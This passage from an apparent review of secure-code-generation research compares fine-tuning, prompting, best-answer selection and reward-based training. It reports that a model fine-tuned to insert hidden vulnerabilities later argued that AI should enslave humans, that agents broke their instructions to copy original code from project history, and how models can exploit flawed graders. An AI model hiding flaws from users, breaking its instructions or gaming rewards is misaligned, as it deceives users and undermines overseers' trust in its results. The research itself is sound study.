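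Fine-tuning did not always beat prompting. For GPT-4.1 in Python, a prompt the model wrote itself cut severity by 88%, while fine-tuning cut it by 83%. For Gemini in Java, fine-tuning reduced the number of flawed programs by 28%, slightly less than the self-written prompt did. A large percentage improvement can also leave many flaws. Before training, 89% of o4-mini's JavaScript programs contained a weakness. Fine-tuning cut the number of flawed programs by 43%, so about half of the programs were still flawed.

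In a smaller experiment on three scenarios, the team combined the methods. Adding the checklist to a fine-tuned model reduced severity further in 76.5% of comparisons, and adding the self-written prompt did so in 47.1%. The team also told models that had not been fine-tuned exactly which secure functions to use. This cut severity by 70% to 73% in Python. In Java, the results ranged from a 37% improvement to a 12% deterioration, so naming the right function evidently does not ensure that a model uses it well in an unfamiliar setting.

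### Which weaknesses remained

Every method, including the weak negative-example prompt, eliminated SQL injection from the four fine-tuned models' code. The checklist, the self-written prompt and fine-tuning also eliminated unsafe deserialisation, a flaw in which a program rebuilds stored data without checking whether an attacker has tampered with it.

Improper input validation and missing rate limiting were much harder to remove. Improper input validation means that a program accepts input without checking that it has the expected form. Missing rate limiting means that a visitor can send any number of requests, which helps attackers guess passwords or overload the server. The self-written prompt never removed more than half the instances of either weakness, and fine-tuning removed only 33% of o4-mini's input-validation flaws. The correct check depends on what input the particular program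 is meant to receive.

CodeQL's rules may explain part of this difficulty. In one Java program that Jahromi and colleagues print, o4-mini passed an email address to a parameterised query, and CodeQL still reported that line as an input-validation weakness. Such warnings accounted for more than 40% of the findings in Java and JavaScript, and some may describe code that no attacker could exploit. CodeQL also counted placeholder passwords, which a developer would have to replace anyway.

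Some fixes created new problems. Models often used a regular expression, a pattern for matching text, to clean up a visitor's input. Some of these patterns were so inefficient that an attacker could stall the program with a carefully chosen input. When DeepSeek was given the prompt it had written itself, it often added code to log what the program was doing, which introduced log injection. Models also struggled with this vulnerability in Veracode's tests.

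Across the 40 combinations of scenario and language, fine-tuning introduced a new type of weakness in about 11% of cases, compared with 19% to 22% for the prompts on the same models. However, it removed all the original weaknesses without adding new ones in only 35% of cases.

### What happened to working code

Jahromi and colleagues used another model, GPT-6 Sol, to write functional tests for the programs. The next table shows the test results alongside the security gains from fine-tuning. All figures are averages over the four fine-tuned models.

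| Language | Fall in severity | Fall in flawed programs | Tests passed before | Tests passed after fine-tuning | Tests passed with self-written prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 87% | 80% | 92% | 90% | 89% |
| Go | 88% | 87% | 86% | 71% | 69% |
| JavaScript | 70% | 51% | 95% | 85% | 83% |
| Java | 75% | 41% | 90% | 94% | 91% |

Python comes closest to a clear success, with far fewer flaws and almost no loss of functionality. Go had the largest security gain but also the largest loss of functionality, so some of the improvement may come from code that does less. These are averages, and results varied widely between models. In JavaScript, GPT-4.1's functionality score fell from 100% to 82% after fine-tuning, while DeepSeek's rose from 89% to 99%. Prompting caused similar losses, so they are not unique to fine-tuning.

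The experiment does not show how much of the code was both secure and working. The team measured security and function separately, and for function it counted the individual tests passed, not the programs that passed all of them.

### Overlap between the training and test examples

The most serious doubt about the fine-tuning results arises because the training sets and the tests used the same ten scenarios, each a partly written program with a gap to fill. Each training example was a secure way to fill one of those gaps. With 54 examples for ten scenarios, the models had seen about five correct answers to each test question.

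The high scores therefore show that a model can learn to reproduce secure solutions to problems it has practised, but not whether it can secure a different program. The comparison with prompting is also uneven, because no prompt contained the answers. Jahromi and colleagues acknowledge that their main experiment cannot distinguish learning how to fix a flaw from familiarity with the scenarios.

They therefore tested the fine-tuned models on three new scenarios, modified from the ones for path traversal (the flaw in the file-server snippet that Akhoundali and colleagues traced), SQL injection and poorly protected passwords. GPT-4.1 improved more on the new Python scenarios than on the originals (severity fell by 83%, compared with 74%), while DeepSeek improved less on the new Java scenarios (61%, compared with 79%). Other results were mixed, but much of the benefit generally carried over to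 unfamiliar code.

This is reasonable evidence that the models did more than memorise. However, the team tested them only on types of weakness that were in the training set, and one of the three new scenarios involved SQL injection, which even the worst prompt had eliminated. The team also trained a separate copy of each model for each language, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on Python improves code in Java.

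### Learning a principle or a pattern

Tessa and colleagues examined whether secure-coding methods make models write secure code however a request is worded, as a programmer who understands the vulnerabilities would. They audited SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec, keeping the programming tasks the same but changing the text that accompanied them. PromSec scans the code a model has written, repairs it with a separate program, and uses the result to improve the prompt for the next attempt, without changing the model's weights.

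Changing the prompts undid part of the gains, as measured by the methods' own metrics. SVEN's rate of secure code fell from 93.7% by as much as 13 points, and SafeCoder's fell from 89.0% by as much as 8 points. PromSec's score rose under every prompt change, which Tessa and colleagues considered suspicious because the score came from the same static analyser that PromSec uses to decide when to stop.

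The team then tested the methods on CodeSecEval, a set of Python tasks with tests for both function and security. CodeQL rated 66% of SVEN's output as secure, 65% of SafeCoder's and 99% of PromSec's. When the team ran the tests, only 6%, 3% and 13% of the output, respectively, was both secure and working. Under the two changes they tried here, the rates ranged from 1% to 5%. The audit also gives "consensus" rates for code that passed the tests and satisfied every analyser. These are higher than the rates for passing the tests alone, which cannot be right for a stricter standard, so the test results are the safer figures.

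Security training may not be the cause of these very low rates. SVEN's and SafeCoder's underlying models were small and old, and CodeGen failed most simple programming problems even without a security prefix. Tessa and colleagues did not report how the unmodified models did on CodeSecEval, so it is unclear whether the training made working code rarer or the models already wrote little of it.

Changing the prompts is more informative because it compares each method with itself. Tessa and colleagues conclude that the methods learned statistical links between certain wording and secure code, without learning the underlying principle. Results with SVEN's insecure prefix support this reading, since the same kinds of change that made code less secure with the secure prefix often made it more secure with the insecure one. The prefix and the surrounding text seem to push the model in different directions,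 with the stronger influence determining the result.

Their conclusion may still be too strong. By the methods' own measures, most of the code remained secure after the changes, so the training did more than teach a habit tied to one exact wording. A model might also have learned a rule but fail to apply it because of other text in the request, much as the Qwen model that Han and colleagues studied identified dangerous characters and then failed to block them. Either way, secure-coding training that weakens when a task is worded differently gives users a useful default, but it can't replace checking the code.

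Fine-tuning on code can also change behaviour that has nothing to do with code. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant inserted vulnerabilities into code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to some unrelated questions, for instance arguing that AI should enslave humans. A control model trained on secure code did not do this, and neither did a model trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user had requested it for a security class. The apparent intent behind the examples therefore seems to matter as well as the code. These results are reassuring for training on secure code, but they are a reason to take care with datasets that contain flawed examples.

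### Fine-tuning compared with choosing the best answer

Kadam's review covers 124 studies that trained models to write better code in some respect, including security, speed and readability. Only 15 measured any quality beyond the one they targeted. Kadam concludes that security training only slightly reduces how often models write working code on benchmarks chosen by the training methods' developers, but that earlier methods show large losses when security and function are tested together. For example, Wu and colleagues, who developed a later method called SecCoderX, measured losses of 14% to 54%.

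Kadam also ran new experiments that compared training with selecting among an ordinary model's answers, a comparison that most studies lack. To select an answer, a user asks the model for several, discards those that fail the tests supplied with the task, and keeps the one with the fewest warnings from a static analyser. This requires no training, so training is worth adding only if it improves on the result.

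Kadam fine-tuned two open-weight Google models, Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 4 26B, on solutions that had passed their tests and produced no analyser warnings. He also gave separate copies preference training on pairs of working solutions, in which the preferred solution had fewer warnings. The warnings covered general code quality as well as security. The table compares these models with ones that had neither kind of training. The rows for flagged code show the share of programs with at least one security warning. The other rows come from CWEval, a benchmark that requires code to pass both functional and security tests.

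| Measure | Untrained, one answer | Untrained, best of four | Fine-tuned, best of four | Preference-trained, best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged code, Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 36% | 32% | 28% |
| Flagged code, Gemma 4 26B | 49% | 38% | 31% | 30% |
| Secure working code, Gemma 4 31B | 49% | 55% | 54% | 55% |
| Secure working code, Gemma 4 26B | 47% | 50% | 56% | 56% |

Training models to avoid a code analyser's warnings reduced the number of warnings more than selecting the best of four outputs from the untrained models did. However, the differences between the two approaches in how often they produced secure, working code were all within the margin of error. BaxBench, which tests finished programs by attacking them, gave the same result.

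Kadam found a similar pattern when he compared 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B. Of the 29 that targeted security, 23 produced fewer warnings on a rule-based benchmark than selecting the best answer did, but only 6 produced more secure working code on CWEval. Ten of the 66 techniques involved training the model, including SafeCoder and some methods for making code faster. Seven of these ten improved on a single answer from the original model on the quality they targeted, but none improved on the best of about four answers on every measure of that quality.

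Selecting the best of four answers takes roughly four times as much computing on every request, and someone has to supply the tests and run the analyser, whereas training is done only once. When Kadam compared the ten training techniques with selecting the best of only two answers, three of the techniques did better. Training therefore looks more like a way to get part of the benefit of selection in advance than a breakthrough in security.

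Fine-tuning on secure code doesn't necessarily make a model worse at programming. On an extended version of HumanEval, Gemma 4 31B's score fell from 96% to 87% after fine-tuning and to 85% after preference training. But on programming contests held after the model's training data ended, neither version differed clearly from the original. Kadam suggests that the HumanEval scores may have fallen because the model had already seen the older problems, or because a score near 100% can fall much further than it can rise.

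The choice of model made a larger difference than either kind of training. Without this training, Claude Opus 5.5 produced secure working code for 75% of the CWEval tasks in one attempt, about 20 percentage points more than either Gemma model achieved with training and four attempts. Across 13 current models, those that solved more contest problems also tended to write more secure code. Kadam's experiments do not show whether the strongest models write more secure code because of deliberate security training or greater general ability.

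## Experiments in rewarding models for secure code

In reinforcement learning, a trainer can reward a model for code that both works and withstands attack. Researchers turned to this method partly because training on examples had often made code safer by making it work less well.

Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, measured this loss with the Effective Safety Rate, which gives credit for secure code only to the extent that the code works:

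Effective Safety Rate = (f₁s₁ + f₂s₂ + … + fₙsₙ) ÷ n

Here n is the number of programs, f is a program's functionality score from 0 to 1, and s is 1 if a checker finds the program secure and 0 if not. If a model writes ten programs that all work perfectly and six of them are secure, its Effective Safety Rate is 60%. If training makes nine of the ten secure, but those nine now pass only half their functional tests, the rate falls to 45%.

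Wu and colleagues compared the example-based methods SafeCoder and ProSec with their own reinforcement learning method, SecCoderX. The table shows Effective Safety Rates averaged over the CWEval and CyberSecEval benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | ProSec | SafeCoder | SecCoderX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 20.0% | 11.6% | 17.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 28.4% | 13.1% | 19.5% | 31.9% |
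| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 32.5% | 20.5% | 20.2% | 35.8% |

In relative terms, the older methods cut the rate by 14% to 54%, while SecCoderX raised it by about 10%, which is only 2.0 to 3.5 percentage points. This gain is also less certain than the losses. On CWEval, SecCoderX gained 3.9 points on one Qwen model and 1.4 on the other, but lost 0.9 on CodeLlama. CyberSecEval, unlike CWEval, has no functional tests, so Wu and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grade how well each program did its job. They checked 50 programs by hand and found its grades mostly right.

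### How SecCoderX works

Reinforcement learning needs requests for the model to answer and a grader to score the answers. Wu and colleagues made both from public collections of known vulnerabilities, which other researchers had assembled to train flaw detectors. These collections contain flawed code but not the requests that might have led someone to write it. Wu and colleagues therefore had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe projects that could need similar code, then write programming tasks likely to lead a model to write code with the same flaw.

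One example starts from a C function that reads a server's default folder from a settings file. The function has a weakness that lets an attacker plant a link leading the program to the wrong file. Gemini proposed a tool that builds software and stores the results in a folder the user chooses, and wrote a request for a Python function to create that folder. The requests were not allowed to mention the weakness or ask for unsafe code. The finished set had about 24,000 requests, covering 24 types of weakness and five programming languages.

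The grader is a reward model with 8 billion weights. It checks a program for the weakness that the request was meant to provoke, writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict. Wu and colleagues trained it on about 37,000 labelled pieces of code with explanations by GPT-4.1, then rewarded it for correct verdicts on further examples. They chose a model over a static analyser because analysers were slower, covered fewer weaknesses, and often needed a complete program that compiles.

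The model being trained writes ten answers to each request. An algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares their rewards and makes the above-average answers more likely. If the reward depended only on the security verdict, the model could learn to write empty programs. Functional tests would prevent that, but the 24,000 invented tasks had none. Wu and colleagues instead compared each answer with the one the model had given to the same request before training.

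The comparison covers length and structure. An answer earns 1 point for length if it is at most 30% shorter or 50% longer than the original. It loses half a point if it is 30% to 50% shorter and 2 points if it falls outside those limits. The structure score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the arrangement of statements matches the original, ignoring names. The full reward is:

reward = format + security + length + security × length × (1 + structure)

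The security score is 2 if the grader finds no flaw and 0 if it finds one, and the format score is 1 if the answer is laid out correctly. A secure program of normal length with a structure score of 0.8 earns 1 + 2 + 1 + 3.6 = 7.6 points. An insecure program of normal length earns 2. An empty program also passes the security check, but its length score of −2 makes the last term negative. Its total is −3, so the model scores lower for deleting everything than for leaving the flaw in.

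Both checks reward resemblance to the old answer, which may have been wrong, and neither runs the program. When Wu and colleagues removed the structure check from the training of the 7B Qwen model, functionality fell by 5.6 points, but security rose enough to raise the Effective Safety Rate by half a point. When they removed the security verdict, the rate fell by 2.6 points, most of the gain from training. The grader's verdicts evidently helped the model learn, even though many were wrong.

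### What an imperfect grader teaches

On average across four sets of labelled code, 59% of the programs that SecCoderX's grader flagged were vulnerable (its precision), and it caught 81% of the vulnerable programs (its recall). At these rates, if half the programs in a set were vulnerable, the grader would also flag more than half of the secure ones. GPT-4.1, a much larger model, did no better overall, with the same precision and a recall of 76%.

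When the grader misses a flaw, the insecure program receives the full security reward, and the model becomes more likely to write similar code. When the grader raises a false alarm, the model loses the reward for a correct defence and may abandon that defence or add needless checks. Random errors would probably do limited harm, because flawed programs would still score worse on average. Consistent errors are more dangerous, because if a grader always approves a certain kind of insecure code, the model can raise its reward by writing more of it.

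In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of grader matters. They trained two Qwen models, with 3 billion and 7 billion weights, and based half of the reward on functional tests and half on a security grader. They compared three security graders: REAL, which uses static analysis; SecCodePRM, a learned reward model; and their own system, FALCON, in which a language model writes scripts that attack the program. FALCON runs the scripts, then uses fixed rules to check the record of what happened for evidence that an attack succeeded. The table shows how often the trained models wrote secure, working code on held-out tasks.

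| Security grader | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| REAL (static analysis) | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| SecCodePRM (learned reward model) | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| REAL and SecCodePRM | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON (attacks on the running program) | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and REAL | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 52.0% | 77.3% |

The model's training reward rose steadily in all six cases, so it did not show which graders were working. When the 3B model trained with REAL or SecCodePRM alone, its held-out results eventually got worse despite the rising reward. Averaging those two graders did not help. Combining either one with FALCON made it much more useful, which suggests that imperfect graders still provide useful information if something else limits how far a model can exploit their mistakes.

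FALCON's task is easier than that of a grader that reads source code, because it only has to determine whether a particular attack succeeded, not whether any attack could. When Le and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the source code of secure programs, it wrongly flagged half of them as insecure, but it flagged only 24% when it read records of attacks on them. FALCON's fixed rules flagged 2.3%. However, the attacks in this comparison came from CWEval, so FALCON did not have to find them. During training, it can penalise only the flaws that its own attacks expose. It also does not penalise a program when the evidence is unclear, because repeated false alarms would push a model towards over-defensive code that works less well.

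Security tests written by people can also be wrong. In *AuraForge*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran two sets of tests on 2,450 working solutions by AI agents, one set written by the projects' developers and the other by an AI system. Both sets caught more than 98% of the vulnerable solutions, but the developers' tests also rejected 16.7% of the secure ones, compared with 2.8% for the AI-written tests. Most of the developers' false alarms came from tests that required a detail of the original fix. For example, a program can stop an intruder by refusing or redirecting the request, but a test that accepts only a refusal will fail a program that redirects. For 33 of the 183 tasks with at least one secure solution, the developers' tests rejected every secure solution. A model trained on those tests could solve such a task securely and still not receive the full reward.

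An agent can also pass accurate tests by looking up the answer, as some did in Compagna's review. In 16% of 5,174 runs on real projects, agents found and used the project's original code, mostly by searching its history, although their instructions prohibited this. Rewarding those runs in training would teach a model to look up answers. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the history and other copies of the code from the training tasks they built.

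### Rewards for parts of a program

Even a correct verdict on a whole program gives a model little guidance about which line led to it, and a security fix is often only a few tokens long. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced SRCode, a method that rewards those tokens directly. A second model, the teacher, marks the tokens that implement a defence, and each one earns a small fixed bonus. If the teacher finds a vulnerability, the program receives a penalty spread evenly over all its tokens.

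On CWEval's Python tasks, SRCode raised the share of a 7B Qwen model's code that was both working and secure from 45.0% to 54.2%. Ordinary reinforcement learning, without the token rewards, reached only 45.8%. In C and C++, SRCode raised the share from 28.9% to 38.5%, while the ordinary method lowered it to 26.9%. These results suggest that models learn more when the reward identifies the relevant code. However, the teacher has to identify both the defences and the flaws, so the student picks up the teacher's blind spots at the level of individual tokens.

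Another way to make rewards more informative is to give partial credit. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, did this in a small pilot with DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, a model so weak that its programs almost never passed a test. A program's functional score was 0.2 if it was valid Python, 0.4 if it also ran without an error and 0.6 if it also printed anything. The remaining 0.4 depended on how many functional tests it passed. The functional score made up 60% of the reward, and the other 40% came from Bandit, a static analyser for Python.

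Sijwali and Saha tested four versions of the model on 20 programming puzzles each. Bandit found no security problems in any of the programs, so all four versions scored 100% for security. But three of the versions failed every test on every puzzle, and the fourth passed at least one test on only one puzzle. Between 40% and 85% of each version's programs were not valid Python. A clean scan of such code means little, because a program that can't run can't do any harm. The average reward for each version was 0.40 or 0.41, almost all of it from the 0.40 given for a clean scan.

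The same problem appeared in their larger comparison of untrained models. StarCoder2 7B had the highest security score, with no security findings in 99.7% of its programs, but only 1.3% of its programs passed all their functional tests. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B solved eleven times as many puzzles but had the lowest security score of the three models, at 96.3%. Choosing a model by its scan results would therefore have meant choosing the one that solved the fewest puzzles. The puzzles also offered few opportunities for insecure code, because the programs only had to read some numbers and print an answer, so Sijwali and Saha could not show whether the security part of their reward had any effect.

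### SecureVibe

The experiments with SecCoderX, SRCode and SecureCodeRL used short, self-contained tasks. In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent that works on whole projects. The study has the same first author as *AuraForge* and is by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, two other universities and Microsoft.

To find out what secure agents do differently, the researchers first gave GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight model Qwen 3.5 35B the same tasks from SusVibes, the benchmark introduced in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2026). Each task requests a feature without mentioning the security problem it could cause. Among solutions that worked, Qwen, the less secure agent, was less than half as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to have planned or tested effectively for the hidden security need. It tended to stop once the feature worked.

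Planning and testing were linked to secure code only when they addressed the relevant flaw. Among GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions, testing for the relevant vulnerability had a correlation of 0.20 with passing the security tests, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Security testing of any kind had a correlation of −0.19. Writing a relevant defence into the code had the strongest correlation, at 0.47. These figures don't prove that planning or testing made the code secure, since some tasks may be easier to plan, test and secure. GPT-5.6 Sol also labelled the solutions, including its own, although it did not see which model had produced each one when it judged relevance.

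Wang and colleagues then built a set of 1,648 training examples around these skills. In 505 of them, an agent builds a feature from an ordinary request. In another 938, the request also specifies the weakness to avoid. In the 95 planning examples, the task is to predict which weaknesses a feature is likely to introduce. In the 110 testing examples, the task is to write a security test that fails on a vulnerable version of the code and passes on the repaired one. A larger open-weight model, MiniMax M2.7, produced all the examples, and the researchers kept only its successful attempts. They fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 35B on the set and then trained the resulting model further in two ways, one using rewards and the other using hints.

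For the reward variant, the agent attempts each task several times. Every attempt ends in a patch, a set of changes to the project's files, which earns a reward according to how far it succeeds:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| The patch passes the functional and security tests | 1 |
| The patch passes only the functional tests | 0.5 |
| The patch fails the functional tests | −0.5 |
| The patch cannot be applied to the project | −0.75 |
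| The agent produces no patch | −1 |

A patch that fails its functional tests earns −0.5 even if it passes the security tests, so an agent gains nothing by writing safe code that does not work. SecureVibe can therefore do without SecCoderX's checks on length and structure. Like SecCoderX, it uses GRPO, which converts each reward into an advantage, a measure of how the attempt compares with the others at the same task:

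advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage (an above-average reward) more likely. Suppose three of four attempts fail and the fourth works but is insecure. The insecure attempt's reward of 0.5 is above the average of −0.25, so training reinforces it. If the other three attempts had been secure and working, the insecure one would have been below average, and training would have discouraged it. The agent thus learns security only on tasks where it sometimes produces code that both works and is secure.

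About 30% of attempts earned the full reward on AutoBaxBench, a set of web back ends in the style of BaxBench, but only 15% did on PatchEval-Gen, whose tasks come from real projects with published vulnerabilities. The hint variant was meant for tasks where success is this rare. It uses two copies of the same model, one given only the ordinary request and the other also given hints written by GPT-5.6 Sol, including inputs that would trigger the flaw. Training uses the rewards from tests and also moves the first copy's choice of each token closer to the second's.

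Hints that named only the type of weakness barely improved security, while hints that gave specific inputs and the correct response to them helped more. Wang and colleagues conclude that the difficult part is working out how a known type of weakness could threaten the specific code at hand.

### Training on secure solutions alone

Wang and colleagues also trained a version of the agent only on successful, secure solutions, without the planning and testing examples. Each cell in the next table shows the share of tasks with working code, followed by the share with secure working code, averaged over three runs.

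| Training | PatchEval-Gen | AutoBaxBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% / 13.3% | 33.7% / 18.5% |
| Secure solutions alone | 62.0% / 9.3% | 48.1% / 27.9% |
| Secure solutions alone, then rewards | 64.0% / 12.7% | 48.3% / 28.3% |
| SecureVibe fine-tuning | 62.0% / 12.7% | 47.7% / 32.2% |
| SecureVibe fine-tuning, then rewards | 60.7% / 14.0% | 51.0% / 33.9% |
| SecureVibe fine-tuning, then hints | 60.0% / 15.3% | 46.8% / 32.9% |

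On PatchEval-Gen, the agent trained only on secure solutions completed more features than the untrained one but wrote less code that was both working and secure. It seems to have copied how the solutions worked without learning why they were safe. SecureVibe's fine-tuning did better on both benchmarks. A training mixture of about the same size that included feature requests and security-focused coding but had no planning or testing examples reached only 10.0% and 24.1%. The gain therefore came from the content of SecureVibe's examples, not their number, although only 205 of the 1,648 were about planning or testing.

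The hint variant produced secure, working code on more tasks than the fine-tuned version it started from, with gains of 2.7 percentage points on PatchEval-Gen and 0.7 on AutoBaxBench. But its share of tasks with working code, secure or not, fell by 2.0 and 0.9 points. Wang and colleagues think the hints sometimes made the model focus on security and neglect the feature. Even after this small loss, the hint variant wrote more working code than the untrained model.

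Most of the differences on PatchEval-Gen are too small to support firm conclusions, since the table covers 100 of its tasks and one point is a single task. The last two rows also need caution because Wang and colleagues appear to have tested those variants on the same tasks they used for the reward and hint stages, 100 from PatchEval-Gen and 420 from AutoBaxBench. Other benchmarks therefore give a better idea of what those variants learned.

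### How far the gains carry over

On BaxBench, the reward variant raised the share of code that both worked and was secure by 6.9 points, and the share of working code from 32.9% to 41.1%. On SusVibes, it raised the share of working code by 13.6 points. The hint variant had the best security result on SusVibes, and its gain in secure working code averaged 4.8 points across the two benchmarks. Neither variant was best everywhere, which fits the idea that rewards work well when success is common and hints help when it is rare.

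Wang and colleagues also looked separately at tasks involving types of weakness that had not appeared in training. SusVibes had 78 such tasks and BaxBench had 140. Each cell again shows the result for working code, followed by the result for secure working code.

| Training | SusVibes, unseen weaknesses | BaxBench, unseen weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% / 7.7% | 31.4% / 10.7% |
| SecureVibe fine-tuning | 30.8% / 12.8% | 33.6% / 13.6% |
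| SecureVibe fine-tuning, then rewards | 33.3% / 15.4% | 39.3% / 17.9% |
| SecureVibe fine-tuning, then hints | 38.5% / 19.2% | 40.0% / 13.6% |

The hint variant made the largest gain, 11.5 points on SusVibes, where it solved 15 of the 78 tasks securely, up from 6. This is better evidence that a model can learn a general lesson than Jahromi and colleagues' results, because they tested their fine-tuned models only on weaknesses covered in training.

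Part of the improvement came from writing more code that worked. On the SusVibes tasks, 38% of the untrained model's working solutions were secure, compared with 50% of the hint variant's. At 38%, the hint variant would still have solved about 11 tasks securely, so better programming can explain more than half of its gain. On BaxBench, the reward variant raised the share of working solutions that were secure from 34% to 45%, and most of its gain came from better security. The hint variant did not change that share, so its additional secure programs came only from writing more code that worked. Training the same model on the same projects for functionality alone would separate the two effects more clearly, but the study does not include this comparison.

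Wang and colleagues also defined "unseen" narrowly. They counted a weakness as unseen if its exact CWE number was missing from the training data, but different numbers can describe similar mistakes. One of the three unseen types in BaxBench is unsafe file upload, which they compare to path traversal, a weakness that was in the training data. The tasks were also familiar in form. BaxBench resembles AutoBaxBench, and the researchers made PatchEval-Gen with the process that had produced SusVibes. The agent learned to handle new projects and some new flaws, but mostly in the kinds of work it was trained on.

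Training did not reduce the model's general programming ability. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with no special focus on security, the untrained model solved 60.9%, the fine-tuned version 65.0%, the reward variant 63.4% and the hint variant 64.7%. These results are clearly better than the losses Wu and colleagues measured for SafeCoder and ProSec, although the model scored highest after fine-tuning, before the reward and hint stages.

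### Would the strongest models benefit?

None of these experiments trained a leading commercial model. Wang and colleagues point out that on SusVibes, their trained agent has a smaller gap than GPT-5.6 Sol between the share of solutions that work and the share that are also secure. This comparison is misleading, because a model that writes little working code can only have a small gap. In the *AuraForge* tests, an untrained Qwen model with 4 billion weights had a gap of 11 points on SusVibes, because only 12.9% of its solutions worked. GPT-5.6 Sol's gap was 63 points, but 21.5% of its solutions were both working and secure, compared with 2.1% of the Qwen model's.

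As in Kadam's experiments, the choice of model mattered more than security training. After SecCoderX training, the 7B Qwen model had an Effective Safety Rate of 35.8%. The 14B version without this training reached 41.8% and GPT-4.1 reached 55.0%, mainly because more of their code worked.

The strongest models still have something to learn. In the same *AuraForge* tests, 84.4% of GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions to SusVibes tasks worked but only 21.5% were also secure, so about three-quarters of its working solutions were insecure. It also writes secure, working solutions often enough for training to reward them. Its 21.5% is between the shares of attempts that earned SecureVibe's full reward, which were 15% on PatchEval-Gen and 30% on AutoBaxBench, though the tasks differ. Le and colleagues' results are also mildly encouraging, because poor graders harmed the larger of their two models less.

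Stronger models may, however, gain less from this training. SecureVibe taught Qwen partly with examples from MiniMax M2.7 and hints from GPT-5.6 Sol, both stronger models. A company training the strongest model has no better model to copy, so it would have to rely on the model's own successes, human experts, or hints drawn from known vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol already plans and tests for security more often than Qwen, so it may benefit less from practising those habits. More capable agents may also be better at finding weaknesses in a grader or looking up the original solution, which would make reliable tests and sealed training environments more important. The companies that hold these models' weights could settle the question by running the same before-and-after comparison on them and publishing the results.

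## Experiments with written security instructions

Training a model requires access to its weights, but anyone who uses a model can tell it to write secure code with very little effort, which is roughly what Grimes proposed. If a sentence or paragraph of instructions were enough, methods such as SecureVibe would be hard to justify.

### Reminders, instruction files and skills

The simplest instruction is a reminder in the request. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested one from BaxBench: "Make sure to follow best practices for security and avoid common vulnerabilities."

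An instruction file gives an agent the same kind of guidance in every session. Secure Code Warrior, the training firm that works with KnowBe4, publishes free security rules for such files. One of its examples, "In this project, we never concatenate SQL strings", would rule out the bank's joined query. The company adds that the rules are not a complete solution. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) cites a study of 2,303 instruction files in which only 14.8% mentioned security at all. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* advises teams to review changes to these files as strictly as changes to their build and release systems, since anyone who can edit the file can influence all the code an agent writes afterwards.

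The best-known published guidance is the Open Source Security Foundation's guide to writing instructions for AI code assistants (OpenSSF, 2025). Its sample text covers topics ranging from parameterised queries to cloud service settings. OpenSSF advises readers to copy only the parts that apply to their project, because irrelevant rules make an assistant more likely to add unnecessary or incorrect code to defend against attacks that can't happen. It also recommends asking the assistant to find problems in its answer and then fix them. It advises against telling a model to act as a security expert, which made results no better or worse in some experiments. OpenSSF bases these recommendations on expert opinion and earlier research, and invites readers to test them.

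A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference material, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. *How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection* (Xue, Akbarpour and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 of the 7,476 public vulnerability-detection skills it found, using four models and 100 flaws in the Linux kernel. The agent found the right function in 24.4% of runs, and in 11.1% it also identified the faulty statement and the type of weakness. The researchers then revised the five best skills based on the flaws those skills had missed, which raised the rate of fully correct answers on 100 new flaws from 6.05% to 11.20%. The content of written guidance evidently matters even when the model stays the same. But these skills were for finding flaws, and Veracode's comparison of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol showed that a model can get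 much better at security work without writing much safer code.

### One paragraph and 400 web applications

Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, tested the effect of adding a fixed paragraph of security requirements to specifications for complete web applications. The 100 specifications ranged from a page that greets a visitor by name to platforms with several types of user. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5 each built every application twice, once from the specification alone and once with the paragraph added. The paragraph required the agent to follow the OWASP Top 10 and listed specific defences, including parameterised queries, strong password hashing, secure cookies, and checks that users can act only on their own data.

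Andročec ran the same set of scanners on all 400 applications. Some scanners inspected the source code, some looked up the installed packages in lists of known flaws, and others sent requests to the running application. They reported an average of 20.1 findings per application without the paragraph and 13.5 with it. After adjusting for the coding tool, the programming language and the complexity of the application, Andročec estimated the reduction at 35%, with a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 40%. The reduction was about the same for both coding tools.

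Most of the reduction came from basic settings, such as cookie protections, less revealing error messages, and security headers, which turn on safeguards in a visitor's browser. Each of these needs to be set correctly only once per application, however large the application is. This may be why the paragraph seemed to help less with complex applications, where the estimated reduction was 26% to 30%, compared with about 40% for simpler ones. Andročec considers this difference only suggestive.

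Although the total fell by a third, the number of high-severity findings rose by a third:

| Source of high-severity findings | Without the paragraph | With the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| The application's own code | 103 | 54 |
| Installed software packages | 198 | 344 |
| Total | 301 | 398 |

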